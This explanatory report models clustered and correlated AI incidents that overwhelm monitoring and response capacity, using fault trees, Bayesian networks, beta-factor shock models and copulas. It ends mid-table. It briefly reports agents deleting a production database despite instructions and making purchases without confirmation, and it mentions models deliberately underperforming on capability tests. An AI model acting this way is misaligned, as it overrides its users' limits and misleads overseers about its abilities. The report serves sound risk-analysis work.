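# Modelling clustered and cascading AI incidents that exhaust monitoring and response capacity

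## What an ordinary risk estimate assumes about incidents

An AI incident is an event in which a deployed AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside its permitted limits. Organisations that run AI systems estimate how often incidents will happen and how much damage each will do, and they size their safeguards accordingly. These estimates usually treat each incident separately. But incidents can arrive in groups, one can set off the next, and a burst of them can occupy the people and tools that would have caught the next failure. Most methods for modelling these effects come from reliability engineering (the study of how equipment fails and how to keep it working), queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) and the mathematics of cyber insurance.

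A hypothetical online shop uses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to maintain its customer database and pay refunds. At 9 a.m. one Tuesday, an agent clearing out old records deletes the table of current orders. An alert goes off within half an hour, and the three engineers on duty stop the agent and begin rebuilding the table from a backup. The work takes them until 9 p.m. and sets off about 300 harmless alerts. At 2 p.m., another agent starts paying some refunds twice. This also triggers an alert, but it appears among the harmless ones and nobody opens it until 8 a.m. the next day.

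Monitoring means the tools and people that watch what an AI system does and raise alerts. Response capacity is the number of alerts or incidents that reviewers, tools and repair teams can handle per unit of time. The shop had plenty on Monday and none to spare by noon on Tuesday. The recovery window runs from the start of a failure until the system and its safeguards are fully restored. For the deleted table, it lasted more than twelve hours, because monitoring was not fully restored while three hundred alerts lay unread. A second failure is one that occurs during the recovery window of an earlier failure, as the double refunds did. The engineers found the deletion in half an hour but took eighteen hours to find the refunds, even though that fault was no harder to see.

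Agents have made mistakes of this sort in real use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation. Those were single failures, and the overlap with a busy repair team is hypothetical.

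### Probability times severity

The simplest risk estimate is a product of two numbers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write it as

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

that is, the chance that the system breaks one of its limits, times the average severity of the harm when it does. Suppose the shop's agents perform 30,000 tasks a month, break a limit in one task out of 5,000, and cost the shop $4,000 on average each time. The estimate comes to 80 cents a task, or six incidents and $24,000 a month.

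Rabanser and colleagues use the same product to score agents in benchmark tests, with a weight of 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 per cent of its tasks and one that commits a high-severity violation in 1 per cent therefore both score 0.01. The researchers leave the safety score out of their overall reliability average because an average would hide rare and extreme harm.

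Kaplan and Garrick (1981) raised this objection long before AI agents existed. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, they called the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They defined risk as a list of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. From this list, an analyst can draw a risk curve, which shows the probability of suffering at least a given level of damage. Multiplying probability by consequence gives only the mean of that curve. The mean is an especially poor summary for AI agents because, as Pan and colleagues point out, severity is heavy-tailed, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. A year of records may contain none of the catastrophic failures.

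However, a risk curve doesn't automatically account for overlapping incidents like the shop's on Tuesday. If an analyst lists "agent deletes a table" and "agent pays refunds twice" as separate scenarios, the list has no entry for both happening together. The overlap would then fall into the residual category that Kaplan and Garrick reserve for scenarios nobody has thought of. Their definition allows the overlap to be a separate scenario, with its own probability and a much larger consequence, but the analyst has to list it first.

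### A constant rate of incidents

An average of six incidents a month leaves open how many to expect in any particular month. The standard tool here is the Poisson model, named after the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson. Its rate is constant: in every short stretch of time an incident has the same small chance of happening, whatever happened before. If the average number per month is λ, the probability of exactly k incidents in a month is

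P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). For λ = 6 the formula gives the following spread.

| Incidents in the month | Probability | Roughly one month in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 6.2% | 16 |
| 3 to 5 | 38.4% | 2.6 |
| 6 to 9 | 47.0% | 2.1 |
| 10 or 11 | 6.4% | 16 |
| 12 or more | 2.0% | 50 |

A month with at least twice the average number of incidents is uncommon but no cause for alarm, since one should occur about every four years. A month with fifteen or more should occur about once in sixty years. An organisation that sees two such months in one year should question the model before assuming bad luck. In a Poisson model the variance of the counts equals their mean, so with a mean of six the standard deviation is √6, or about 2.4 incidents. Statisticians call counts overdispersed when they vary more than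 independent incidents at a constant rate would.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes assuming a constant failure rate as standard practice for hardware, on the conditions that the parts do not wear out and that testing has already removed those with early defects. AI systems do not wear out either, but their operators keep changing them. Pan and colleagues advise retesting whatever a new prompt, model, tool or policy touches, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold. A rate also needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the amount of use over which one counts incidents, such as miles, task-hours or tool calls. If the shop doubles its agents' workload, six incidents a month become twelve even though the agents are no worse.

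### Fault trees and event trees

Neither the product nor the Poisson model represents how an incident gets past the safeguards. Engineers use fault trees and event trees for that. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of these trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

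A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted outcome, the top event, to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose the top event is that a wrongful deletion in the shop's database is still undetected at the end of the day. An automated monitor screens every deletion, and a human reviewer separately reads the day's change log. The top event happens only if both miss the deletion, so an AND gate joins the two misses. The reviewer can miss it by skipping the entry or by reading and misjudging it, so an OR gate joins those two failures. Suppose the monitor misses 5 per cent of wrongful deletions, while the reviewer skips 2 per cent and misjudges 8 per cent.

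When the input probabilities are small, the probability at an OR gate is approximately their sum, 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. The exact figure is slightly lower because the sum counts any overlap twice. The probability at an AND gate is the product of its inputs, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so one wrongful deletion in 200 stays hidden.

The multiplication is where independence comes in. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The rule that always holds, for any events A and B, is

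P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and only under independence may one put plain P(B) in the last place. NASA also works out the opposite extreme, in which B always happens when A does. The product then rises to P(A). For the shop that means 0.05, one deletion in 20 instead of one in 200. Something close to this is easy to imagine. A deletion that looks like routine housekeeping may fool the monitor and the reviewer for the same reason. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, a set of slides on probabilistic risk assessment, has a plain mechanical example: two valves on redundant lines, alike in design, manufacture, duty and surroundings, fail together more often than their separate failure rates would suggest. Pan and colleagues carry the warning over to systems of several AI agents, where they advise against multiplying the reliabilities of the components without evidence that the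 multiplication is legitimate.

An event tree runs the other way, forwards from an initiating event through each safeguard in turn. In the method described in a University of Idaho textbook, the analyst defines the system's boundaries, finds the initiating events, identifies the countermeasures for each, draws the branches, assigns a failure probability to every countermeasure (using a fault tree where no figure exists), and calculates the overall probability of each outcome. Suppose for simplicity that all six of the shop's monthly incidents are wrongful deletions. The monitor stops 95 per cent of them, and the reviewer notices 90 per cent of the rest on the same day. If both miss a deletion, a backup recovers the data in 80 per cent of cases.

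| Path through the tree | Calculation | Times per month |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor stops the deletion | 6 × 0.95 | 5.7 |
| Monitor misses it, reviewer notices | 6 × 0.05 × 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Both miss it, backup recovers the data | 6 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80 | 0.024 |
| Both miss it, backup fails | 6 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 | 0.006 |

The shop should expect to lose data permanently about once in fourteen years. The diagram does not require the analyst to treat failures as independent, because each branch can hold a conditional probability, such as the reviewer's chance of missing a deletion given that the monitor has missed it and the reviewer has had a very bad day. The problem arises when the analyst gives each branch a single fixed probability, usually one from calm conditions.

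### Three assumptions

Ordinary estimates of this kind, then, rest on three assumptions:

1. Incidents are independent of one another.
2. Safeguards are fully available at each incident.
3. Recovery is complete before the next incident begins.

A risk estimate may assume that incidents are independent of each other, and also that the safeguards within one incident are independent. Either assumption can be wrong without the other. Incidents are not independent if several products use the same faulty model, or if one incident temporarily raises the chance of later ones. Triggering models represent the second case directly. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that modellers can rarely justify this assumption.

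In fairness to the engineers, the assumption about safeguards is a little cruder than their actual practice. A fault tree can include a safeguard that is sometimes out of service. NASA approximates the share of time for which a repairable component is unavailable as its failure rate multiplied by its repair time. A monitoring tool that breaks down once in 1,000 hours and takes ten hours to repair is unavailable about 1 per cent of the time. But this is a fixed average. It can be perfectly accurate over the year and far too low on a particular Tuesday, if the hours of outage tend to be the hours in which incidents happen. Human reviewers pose the same problem in a less visible form, since nobody logs them as out of service when three hundred alerts are waiting. (Queueing theory connects the workload to the wait.)

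The assumption that recovery is complete before the next incident conflicts with the Poisson model itself. Six incidents in a thirty-day month average 0.2 a day, so the chance of at least one in the next 24 hours is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. If recovery takes a full day, nearly one incident in five will be followed by another before recovery is over, even if incidents share no cause and do not trigger one another.

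On Tuesday afternoon, the reviewer is helping with the repair and reads nothing, so the chance of a miss at the review branch of the event tree rises from 0.10 to 1. The backup system is busy with the first restoration, and if it cannot take on another in time, its chance of failure rises from 0.20 to 1. The rate of permanent loss then increases fiftyfold, from 0.006 to 0.3 a month, for as long as this lasts, even though the agents' behaviour hasn't changed since Monday.

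### The same average, a different worst week

Suppose two deployments each have 72 incidents a year, or six a month on average. In both, the response team can handle five a week.

The first deployment follows the Poisson model. Most weeks have at most two incidents, and in about four years out of five the worst week has four or five, which stretches the team but doesn't overwhelm it. The second deployment has 40 incidents spread thinly over 50 weeks and 16 incidents in each of the other two weeks, perhaps after faulty updates. Each of those two weeks contains a cluster, a group of incidents closer together in time than independent arrivals would produce. (Under the Poisson model, the probability of 16 or more incidents in a given week is about two in a trillion.) The team handles five incidents in each of these weeks, and 11 are still waiting when the week ends.

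If every incident caused the same loss, both deployments would have the same yearly loss, and the simple product would be right about both. But incidents that wait usually cause larger losses. A careful analyst may capture some of the extra loss, because the average severity in the records includes the bad weeks. Even then, the product spreads the loss evenly over the year and doesn't show that the second team needs help with sixteen incidents at once. A typical week wouldn't show this either, because the second deployment has the lower incident rate for fifty weeks of the year.

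## How AI risk assessments treat linked incidents

An analyst would need a risk model to warn the second team about its sixteen-incident weeks. A risk model explicitly represents how hazards lead to harm, with probabilities and severities attached. Researchers have published three detailed methods for building one for AI. The methods are meant for harm to society, such as cyberattacks that criminals carry out with the help of AI, rather than the daily running of agents like the shop's, but the arithmetic of linked incidents is much the same in both settings. The shop's Tuesday suggests checking whether each method can represent correlated incidents (incidents that tend to happen together), a second failure that arrives some hours after the first, and safeguards that run out of capacity.

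### How the three methods work

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt the techniques that engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft. A team of assessors goes through a catalogue of the AI system's characteristics: what it can do, which hazardous subjects it knows about, what access it has, and which parts of society it can affect. For each entry, they write scenarios that lead step by step from the system to a harm. They then rate every scenario's severity on a six-level scale and its likelihood on a nine-level scale, whose top level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10 and whose bottom level covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. A fixed table converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. The likelihood comes from the steps. In a simplified case,

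P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse).

The method exists as a spreadsheet, which was still in early user testing when its authors described it.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the annual loss from cyberattacks in dollars. For example, if 20 criminal groups each attempt an attack five times a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $3 million, the expected loss is 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $3 million, or $6 million a year. The 2 per cent is the product of the probabilities that each step of the attack succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. The starting values come from historical figures and assume no AI. Experts then estimate how each value would change if the criminals had an AI model that could solve benchmark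 tasks up to a certain difficulty.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' estimates. It picks a value for each uncertain number from the range the experts gave, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Murray and colleagues have applied the method extensively to cyberattacks. In a small check of their estimates, they slipped false values for three of twelve probabilities into the material for one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The check tested individual estimates but not how they depend on one another.

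The third method uses Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable with a set of possible states, and each arrow runs from one variable (the parent) to another that it influences. Each node has a table giving the probabilities of its states for each combination of its parents' states. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using these networks to judge whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold, the point at which society should no longer tolerate the risk. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails. Nodes such as the AI's command of language and the quality of the company's email filter lead to a final node, whether an employee opens the malicious email. The network is only an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues call their trial versions toys.

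The shop could draw its own small network, with an arrow from the team (busy or free) to an important alert (missed or caught). Suppose the team is busy 5 per cent of the time. A free reviewer misses the alert with probability 0.10, as before, and a busy one always misses it. The overall chance of a miss is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145. The analyst can also work backwards from a missed alert to the probability that the team was busy, which rises from 5 per cent to 0.05 / 0.145, or about 34 per cent.

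### Correlated incidents

In a Bayesian network, correlation comes from shared parents. Suppose two alerts go off at the same time, and whether the team is busy is a parent of both outcomes. The team has a 5 per cent chance of being busy, in which case it misses both alerts. Otherwise, it has a 10 per cent chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses both is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10, or about 6 per cent. The overall chance of missing any one alert is 0.145, so an analyst who treated the two misses as independent would square that and get about 2 per cent. The network gives the higher figure without a separate parameter for the correlation.

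Murray and colleagues join their steps in a Bayesian network too, and they use shared parents for causes such as an attacker's skill, which affects several steps of an attack at once. They leave out copulas, which are functions for tying probabilities together when nobody can name the common cause. They also assume that alternative routes to the same goal are independent, so that the chance of at least one working is

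P(success) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)...

If two routes each work 30 per cent of the time and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51 per cent. If both rely on the same weakness, so that they always work or fail together, the chance is only 30 per cent, and assuming independence overstates the risk. In the shop example, where a deletion stayed hidden only if both the monitor and the reviewer missed it, the same assumption understated the risk. An analyst therefore can't correct for assumed independence by adding a safety margin in one direction.

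Murray and colleagues also leave out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. They expect better odds to attract more attackers but do not measure the effect. Suppose a year is equally likely to bring 100 attempts with a 1 per cent success rate or 300 attempts with a 3 per cent success rate. The average number of successful attacks is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, but multiplying the average number of attempts (200) by the average success rate (2 per cent) gives only 4.

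Murray and colleagues worry most about correlated errors in their evidence. Their estimates depend on tests of what AI models can do. If the testers didn't try hard enough, or if an AI model deliberately performed below its ability (known as sandbagging), the estimates in all the risk models are too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh every other one in the risk models as those models become more detailed.

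Wisakanto and colleagues treat correlation qualitatively. They give assessors a list of "propagation operators", which are labels for the ways a harm can spread or grow. In one example, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. The small harms add up over time (accrual), and other hospitals adopt similar models and make the same errors (correlation). An assessor who applies an operator writes a new scenario and rates it like any other. This is a good way to add linked incidents to the list of scenarios, a step that Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk left to the analyst. However, the assessor has to judge the new scenario's likelihood without a formula for how often the linked failures coincide, and Wisakanto and colleagues say the field still needs methods for correlated failures across several AI systems.

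Their summary of the results can also hide overlaps. It shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so that an average doesn't dilute the worst one. If "agent deletes a table" and "agent pays refunds twice" both have level 4, the summary shows a 4 regardless of how often the two coincide. A separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a reader can at least see that there are two.

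### A second failure after a delay

None of the three methods tracks time within a scenario. Murray and colleagues calculate risk over one year with a static network. It includes the order of the steps in an attack, but not the time between them or how long the victim takes to recover.

Murray and colleagues considered two methods that include such times. A Markov model describes a system that moves between states, such as "working" and "under repair", with a rate for each move. A stochastic Petri net is similar but can follow several processes at once. They decided against both because the number of states grows quickly and the rates are rarely known. Ten safeguards that can each be working or under repair have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states. The static network was a reasonable choice for estimating a yearly loss from little data, but it is a poor fit for the shop because the trouble there was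 over in a day.

The spread of results from the Monte Carlo simulation doesn't capture bad weeks. Murray and colleagues explain that it reflects only the experts' uncertainty about the numbers and leaves out the chance variation from one year to another. If the experts were certain of the yearly rate and the average loss, the simulation would return the same single figure for both deployments with 72 incidents a year, even though one has steady arrivals and the other has two terrible weeks. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates the total when a few events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those extreme cases separately.

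Assessors using Wisakanto and colleagues' method can write a scenario in which a second failure strikes during recovery. The scenario's likelihood applies to the whole assessment period, so they would have to calculate the chance of an overlap outside the method and enter the result. The likelihood levels are so wide that the scenario would usually stay at the same level even if a longer recovery doubled that chance.

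Jackson and colleagues come closest to addressing recovery times when they include the mean time to contain an attack in their list of evidence for the defensive side of their network. This time could set a node to "fast" or "slow", which would change the probability of harm. But the network doesn't represent the passage of time, so it can't model a second attack that arrives before defenders have contained the first.

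### Safeguards that run out of capacity

Murray and colleagues point out that AI may let attackers overcome previously sufficient defences by attacking faster and more widely. Their formula leaves out this effect because it multiplies the number of attempts by a success rate that doesn't change with that number. Suppose defenders face 1,000 attempts a year and 1 per cent succeed, giving ten successful attacks. If the attempts triple, the formula gives thirty. But if the defenders can properly investigate only 2,000 attempts a year, and 5 per cent of the rest succeed, the total is 2,000 × 0.01 + 1,000 × 0.05 = 70. An expert could allow for this by giving a higher success rate, but would first need to know how many attempts to assume and how many the defenders can handle.

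Jackson and colleagues include defences as nodes, along with the cost of a defence and the chance that a company applies it properly. Their sample threshold also includes attackers outpacing defenders, measured by how easily the defenders can stop an attack and recover from it. They would still need to add an arrow from the attacks back to the state of the defences.

In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, assessors record the system's safeguards at the start. They can add "the reviewers are overwhelmed" as a step in a scenario and give it a probability. The method doesn't include a measure of how much the reviewers can handle, so the assessors would have to calculate that probability separately or use their judgement.

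| Method | Correlated incidents | Second failure after a delay | Safeguards that run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated scenarios (Wisakanto and colleagues) | Described in words and rated by judgement | Only if assessors write the scenario; no timing | Only as a step in a scenario; no measure of capacity |
| Simulated yearly loss (Murray and colleagues) | Partly: shared causes inside a scenario, but independent routes | No: one static year | No: the success rate ignores the number of attempts |
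| Bayesian network for thresholds (Jackson and colleagues) | Yes, through shared parents | Not in the static version | Defences are nodes, but attacks cannot wear them down |

Engineers in other fields have gone further with Bayesian networks. Jackson and colleagues cite their use in modelling domino effects in industrial plants, where a small failure in one unit can cascade into a disaster. They suggest the same technique could apply to AI agents, but their own example does not include a cascade.

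### Why a Bayesian network cannot contain a loop

In the shop's small network, the arrow runs from the team to the alert. In real life, the influence also runs the other way, because a missed alert lets a fault grow and the larger fault keeps the team busy. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain both arrows because it must be a directed acyclic graph, in which no path along the arrows leads back to its starting node.

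The reason is that the network calculates the probability of any complete combination of states by multiplying one factor for each node, the probability of that node's state given the states of its parents. This works if at least one node has no parents and the calculation can start there. Suppose the shop's analyst ignores the rule and adds an arrow from the alert back to the team. The team is busy with probability 0.6 after a missed alert and 0.05 after a caught one. The products are as follows.

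| Team | Alert | P(alert given team) × P(team given alert) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Missed | 1 × 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Busy | Caught | 0 × 0.05 | 0 |
| Free | Missed | 0.10 × 0.4 | 0.040 |
| Free | Caught | 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.855 |

These four cases cover every possibility, so their probabilities should add up to 1. They add up to 1.495, and the network is meaningless.

Time-indexed nodes avoid this problem. The analyst replaces "team" with "team at nine o'clock", "team at ten o'clock" and so on, and does the same for the alerts. The team's state at nine affects the nine o'clock alert, which affects the team at ten. Every arrow between hours points forward in time, so no path leads back to its start. Suppose one important alert arrives each hour, and the team begins with the usual 5 per cent chance of being busy. That chance rises to 13 per cent in the second hour and 17 per cent in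 the third, and levels off at about 21 per cent. The chance of missing an alert rises from 14.5 per cent to about 29 per cent, whereas the static network would give 14.5 per cent for every hour.

An analyst could represent the delayed second failure in the same way, with a node for each hour that holds the state of the repair. The chance of catching the double refunds would depend on that state at 2 p.m., when the refunds began. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, which followed a workshop with 22 experts, confirms that time-indexed nodes are technically feasible but adds that they greatly increase the number of parameters and the uncertainty.

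Modelling a day in hourly steps requires 24 copies of each variable. The analyst can save work by using the same values for every hour, but this assumes that the probabilities don't change with the time of day. Nodes with many parents require large probability tables even without time steps. If all variables have two states, a node with three parents requires a table of eight rows, and one with ten parents requires 1,024.

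The workshop paper mentions that modellers could instead rebuild a static network often or switch to agent-based modelling, which simulates many individual actors and their interactions. Frequent rebuilding would keep up with new attack methods, but it wouldn't capture a team going from free to overwhelmed within hours. Participants also doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep its models current.

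### The case for few parameters

The workshop brought together experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance. The resulting paper criticises most current models for assuming independence without justification and for describing only a snapshot, usually one likely line of attack against a fixed defence. Real attacks can last for weeks, and both sides change their tactics during that time. The paper also gives an example of correlated quantities. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so an analyst who estimates the two abilities separately will miss the cases in which both are high.

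This criticism comes from people who build such models, since all three methods' lead authors helped write the paper. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) agree in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published estimates tend to overlook dependencies between events. Murray co-wrote both papers, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The second paper outlines a system in which regulators would require developers to model dependencies and independent experts would audit the results.

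The workshop paper nevertheless makes a strong case for keeping models small. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that may be correlated, so five parameters have 10 pairs and twenty have 190. Hardly any data exist for estimating these correlations, and experts who struggle to estimate one probability will not find it easier to estimate how two vary together. The paper warns that the additional estimates can be too uncertain to be worth including. Many participants doubted that greater complexity was worthwhile with the data now available. A detailed model can look accurate even when its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

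A modeller who leaves out a correlation is in effect assuming that it is zero. If the modeller knows that two failures tend to happen together but not how strongly, zero is a worse guess than almost any moderate positive number.

Assuming that failures are independent can also lead to the wrong purchase. Suppose the shop considers buying a second copy of its monitor. If the copies failed independently, the rate of hidden deletions would fall from one in 200 to one in 4,000. If they miss the same deletions, the second copy catches nothing more, and the money would be better spent on another reviewer.

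If ten parameters depend mainly on one common cause, a modeller can represent most of the correlation with a single parent node and ten arrows, rather than leaving out the correlations or specifying all 45. Sensitivity analysis, which the workshop paper recommends for judging the quality of a model, can show where more effort is worthwhile. The analyst varies one uncertain number over its plausible range, and if the result barely changes, a rough value is enough. In the shop's case, the chance that the reviewer misses what the monitor has missed could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1, and the number of hidden deletions varies tenfold over that range, so this dependency is worth including even in a very small model.

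The paper also recommends building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models may give different estimates of yearly damage but still show that the same safeguard would help most, which is enough for many decisions. For linked incidents, an analyst could usefully compare a model that treats incidents as independent with one that makes the main dependency as strong as the analyst considers plausible. If the same safeguard helps most in both, the shop can buy it without estimating the exact correlation.

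### What developers' thresholds leave out

AI developers publish safety frameworks that define when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in company frameworks published up to 2025, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The thresholds mostly concern what kind of attacker a single model helps or what it can do, such as find unknown software flaws, invent new methods of attack, or carry out a whole attack without human help. None of the thresholds they quote includes a number of simultaneous incidents or the size of the response team.

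They found few numbers and generally no explicit probabilities. The start-up Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of an attacker's productivity as a threshold, but OpenAI later removed that threshold.

One of Meta's thresholds comes closest to addressing limited response capacity. It applies if AI can find and exploit critical flaws in popular software before defenders can find and repair them, which depends partly on how fast the defenders work, and therefore on how much other work they have. Meta describes the flaws as ones that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find, but the quoted definition doesn't include how many flaws defenders can repair in that time.

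## Failures that share a cause

The sixteen-incident weeks in the comparison of two deployments could have followed faulty updates. An update to an AI model changes every product built on that model at the same time, so one mistake can cause incidents in all of them. A tool that starts returning dates in a new format can cause incidents in every agent that calls it, and a supplier's outage can cause them in every agent that relies on its service. Several failures produced by one underlying cause are a shared-cause failure, which reliability engineers call a "common-cause failure".

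The worst case for the shop is a cause that affects an agent and its monitor together. If both run on the same model and that model misreads the refund policy, the agent pays a customer twice and the monitor approves the payment. Adding copies of the agent may not help. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that extra copies can't correct an error they all receive from the same earlier step.

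Outsiders can't always tell that two models share a cause of failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. One model from Google and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A customer who used each model to check the other would have gained very little.

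### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put a number on a shared cause. A fraction β of each component's failures strikes all the components at once, and the rest happen independently. If each of n components fails with probability Q, then

P(all fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

Suppose three monitors each miss one harmful action in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If 10 per cent of each monitor's misses come from a cause that all three share (β = 10 per cent), the probability of a joint miss rises about a thousandfold, to roughly one in 1,000. The shared cause contributes 0.10 × 0.01, and independent failures add less than one in a million.

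| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The second monitor is worth having, but the third and fourth add almost nothing because they can't reduce the misses that share a cause. Halving β would halve the joint misses, which no number of extra monitors could do.

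β is hard to estimate. If joint misses occur once in 1,000 harmful actions, a team would need about 10,000 such actions to see ten joint misses. Hardware engineers usually take a value between 1 and 10 per cent, often from a checklist about how well the components are separated. No such checklist has a track record for AI.

Tunctürk and colleagues have nevertheless applied the model to AI agents. Their system reads official hazard statements for chemicals from web pages. Three AI models read each page separately, and a program keeps the statements that at least two of them report. On chemicals with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. The researchers assumed values for the shared fraction, from 0 to 100 per cent, rather than measuring it. Across that range, the upper estimate of the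 system's failure rate rose only from 6.2 to 7.2 per cent.

This seemingly reassuring result follows from the formula. Because the three models differ so much in quality, the researchers applied the fraction to the failures of the best one, which hardly ever fails, so few failures could be shared. The formula leaves out causes that affect only Gemini and Qwen, although those two together can outvote GPT-5-mini.

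### Shocks that hit some components and spare others

The statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published a more flexible model in 1967. In it, shocks arrive at random, each type at its own constant rate, and each type knocks out a particular set of components. For two components, let λ₁ be the rate of shocks that hit only the first, λ₂ the rate of those that hit only the second, and λ₁₂ the rate of those that hit both. The probability that the first component lasts beyond time s and the second beyond time t is

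e^(−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t)).

The last term contains the later of the two times because a shock that hits both components must not occur before then. The beta-factor model is the special case in which every shock hits either one component or all of them.

The shop's analyst could list the known causes and give each a rate.

| Shock | Times a year | What it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the records agent's instructions | 6 | Records agent |
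| Fault in the refund agent's instructions | 6 | Refund agent |
| Fault in the monitor's settings | 3 | Monitor |
| Change to a database tool | 2 | Both agents |
| Faulty model update | 1 | Both agents and the monitor |

Each agent fails nine times a year and the monitor fails four times. Suppose every monitor failure lasts a day. An analyst who had only these totals and assumed the failures were independent would expect one of the 18 agent failures to happen on a day without monitoring about once every five years. According to the table, the model update alone causes two such failures every year.

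Shared shocks are also one source of overdispersion. The shop has 18 shocks a year but 22 failures, because some shocks cause two or three failures. This raises the variance of the yearly count to 32, compared with 22 if the failures were independent. Triggering can also produce excess variance, so the variance alone doesn't identify the cause.

A shock could hit any of 1,023 possible sets of components in a ten-component system, so an analyst has to start from known dependencies such as a common model or supplier. A variant of the model covers shocks that may break only some of the components they hit. If a faulty update reaches 40 customers and breaks each one's system with probability 0.3, it causes 12 failures on average. Reliability engineers have used such shock models for decades, but the models appear to be untested on AI systems.

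### Copulas and borrowed distributions

Components in the shock model either work or fail. Losses and delays can take any value, and for these analysts often use copulas, which Murray and colleagues left out of their method. A copula joins the separate distributions of several quantities into one joint distribution. Sklar's theorem, the basic result on the subject, guarantees that any joint distribution F of two quantities can take the form

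F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y)).

F₁(x) is the probability that the first quantity is at most x. F₁ converts a loss in dollars into a rank between 0 and 1, and F₂ does the same for the second quantity. The copula C takes only these ranks as inputs, so an analyst can estimate the size of database losses from one set of records and the size of refund losses from another, and choose separately how strongly the two are related.

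In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes using copulas for workflows in which AI takes over some steps. Because there is hardly any data on AI failures, Perrier suggests starting with "lookalike" distributions, which are borrowed from comparable processes and adjusted as real data arrive. Touzet and colleagues, who include Perrier, also list copulas among the methods worth adapting to AI.

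Perrier's example is an imaginary business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Picking by hand takes ten time units on average. An AI-driven robot takes eight, except that in 2 per cent of cases its time comes from a distribution with very long delays. A Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from the bell curve, links the three stages. When AI runs all three, the chance that the total time exceeds 30 units falls from 17 to 5 per cent, but the average over the worst 5 per cent of cases rises from 50 to 63.

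This example demonstrates the method but is not evidence about AI, because Perrier chose the rare disasters, their size and the correlations. In a second version, which uses a Markov chain and another set of assumed numbers, full automation is worse on every measure, including the average.

### The choice of copula matters most in the tail

Suppose the shop compares its daily losses from database faults and from refund faults, and finds that for two days picked at random, the day with the larger database loss also has the larger refund loss two times out of three. Many copulas can reproduce that figure exactly, including the Gaussian, the Gumbel (in which very high values tend to occur together) and the Clayton (in which very low values do). They differ in how often both losses are extreme on the same day.

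| Dependence | Both in their worst 10% of days | Both in their worst 1% | Both in their worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Clayton | 1 in 55 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 500,000 |
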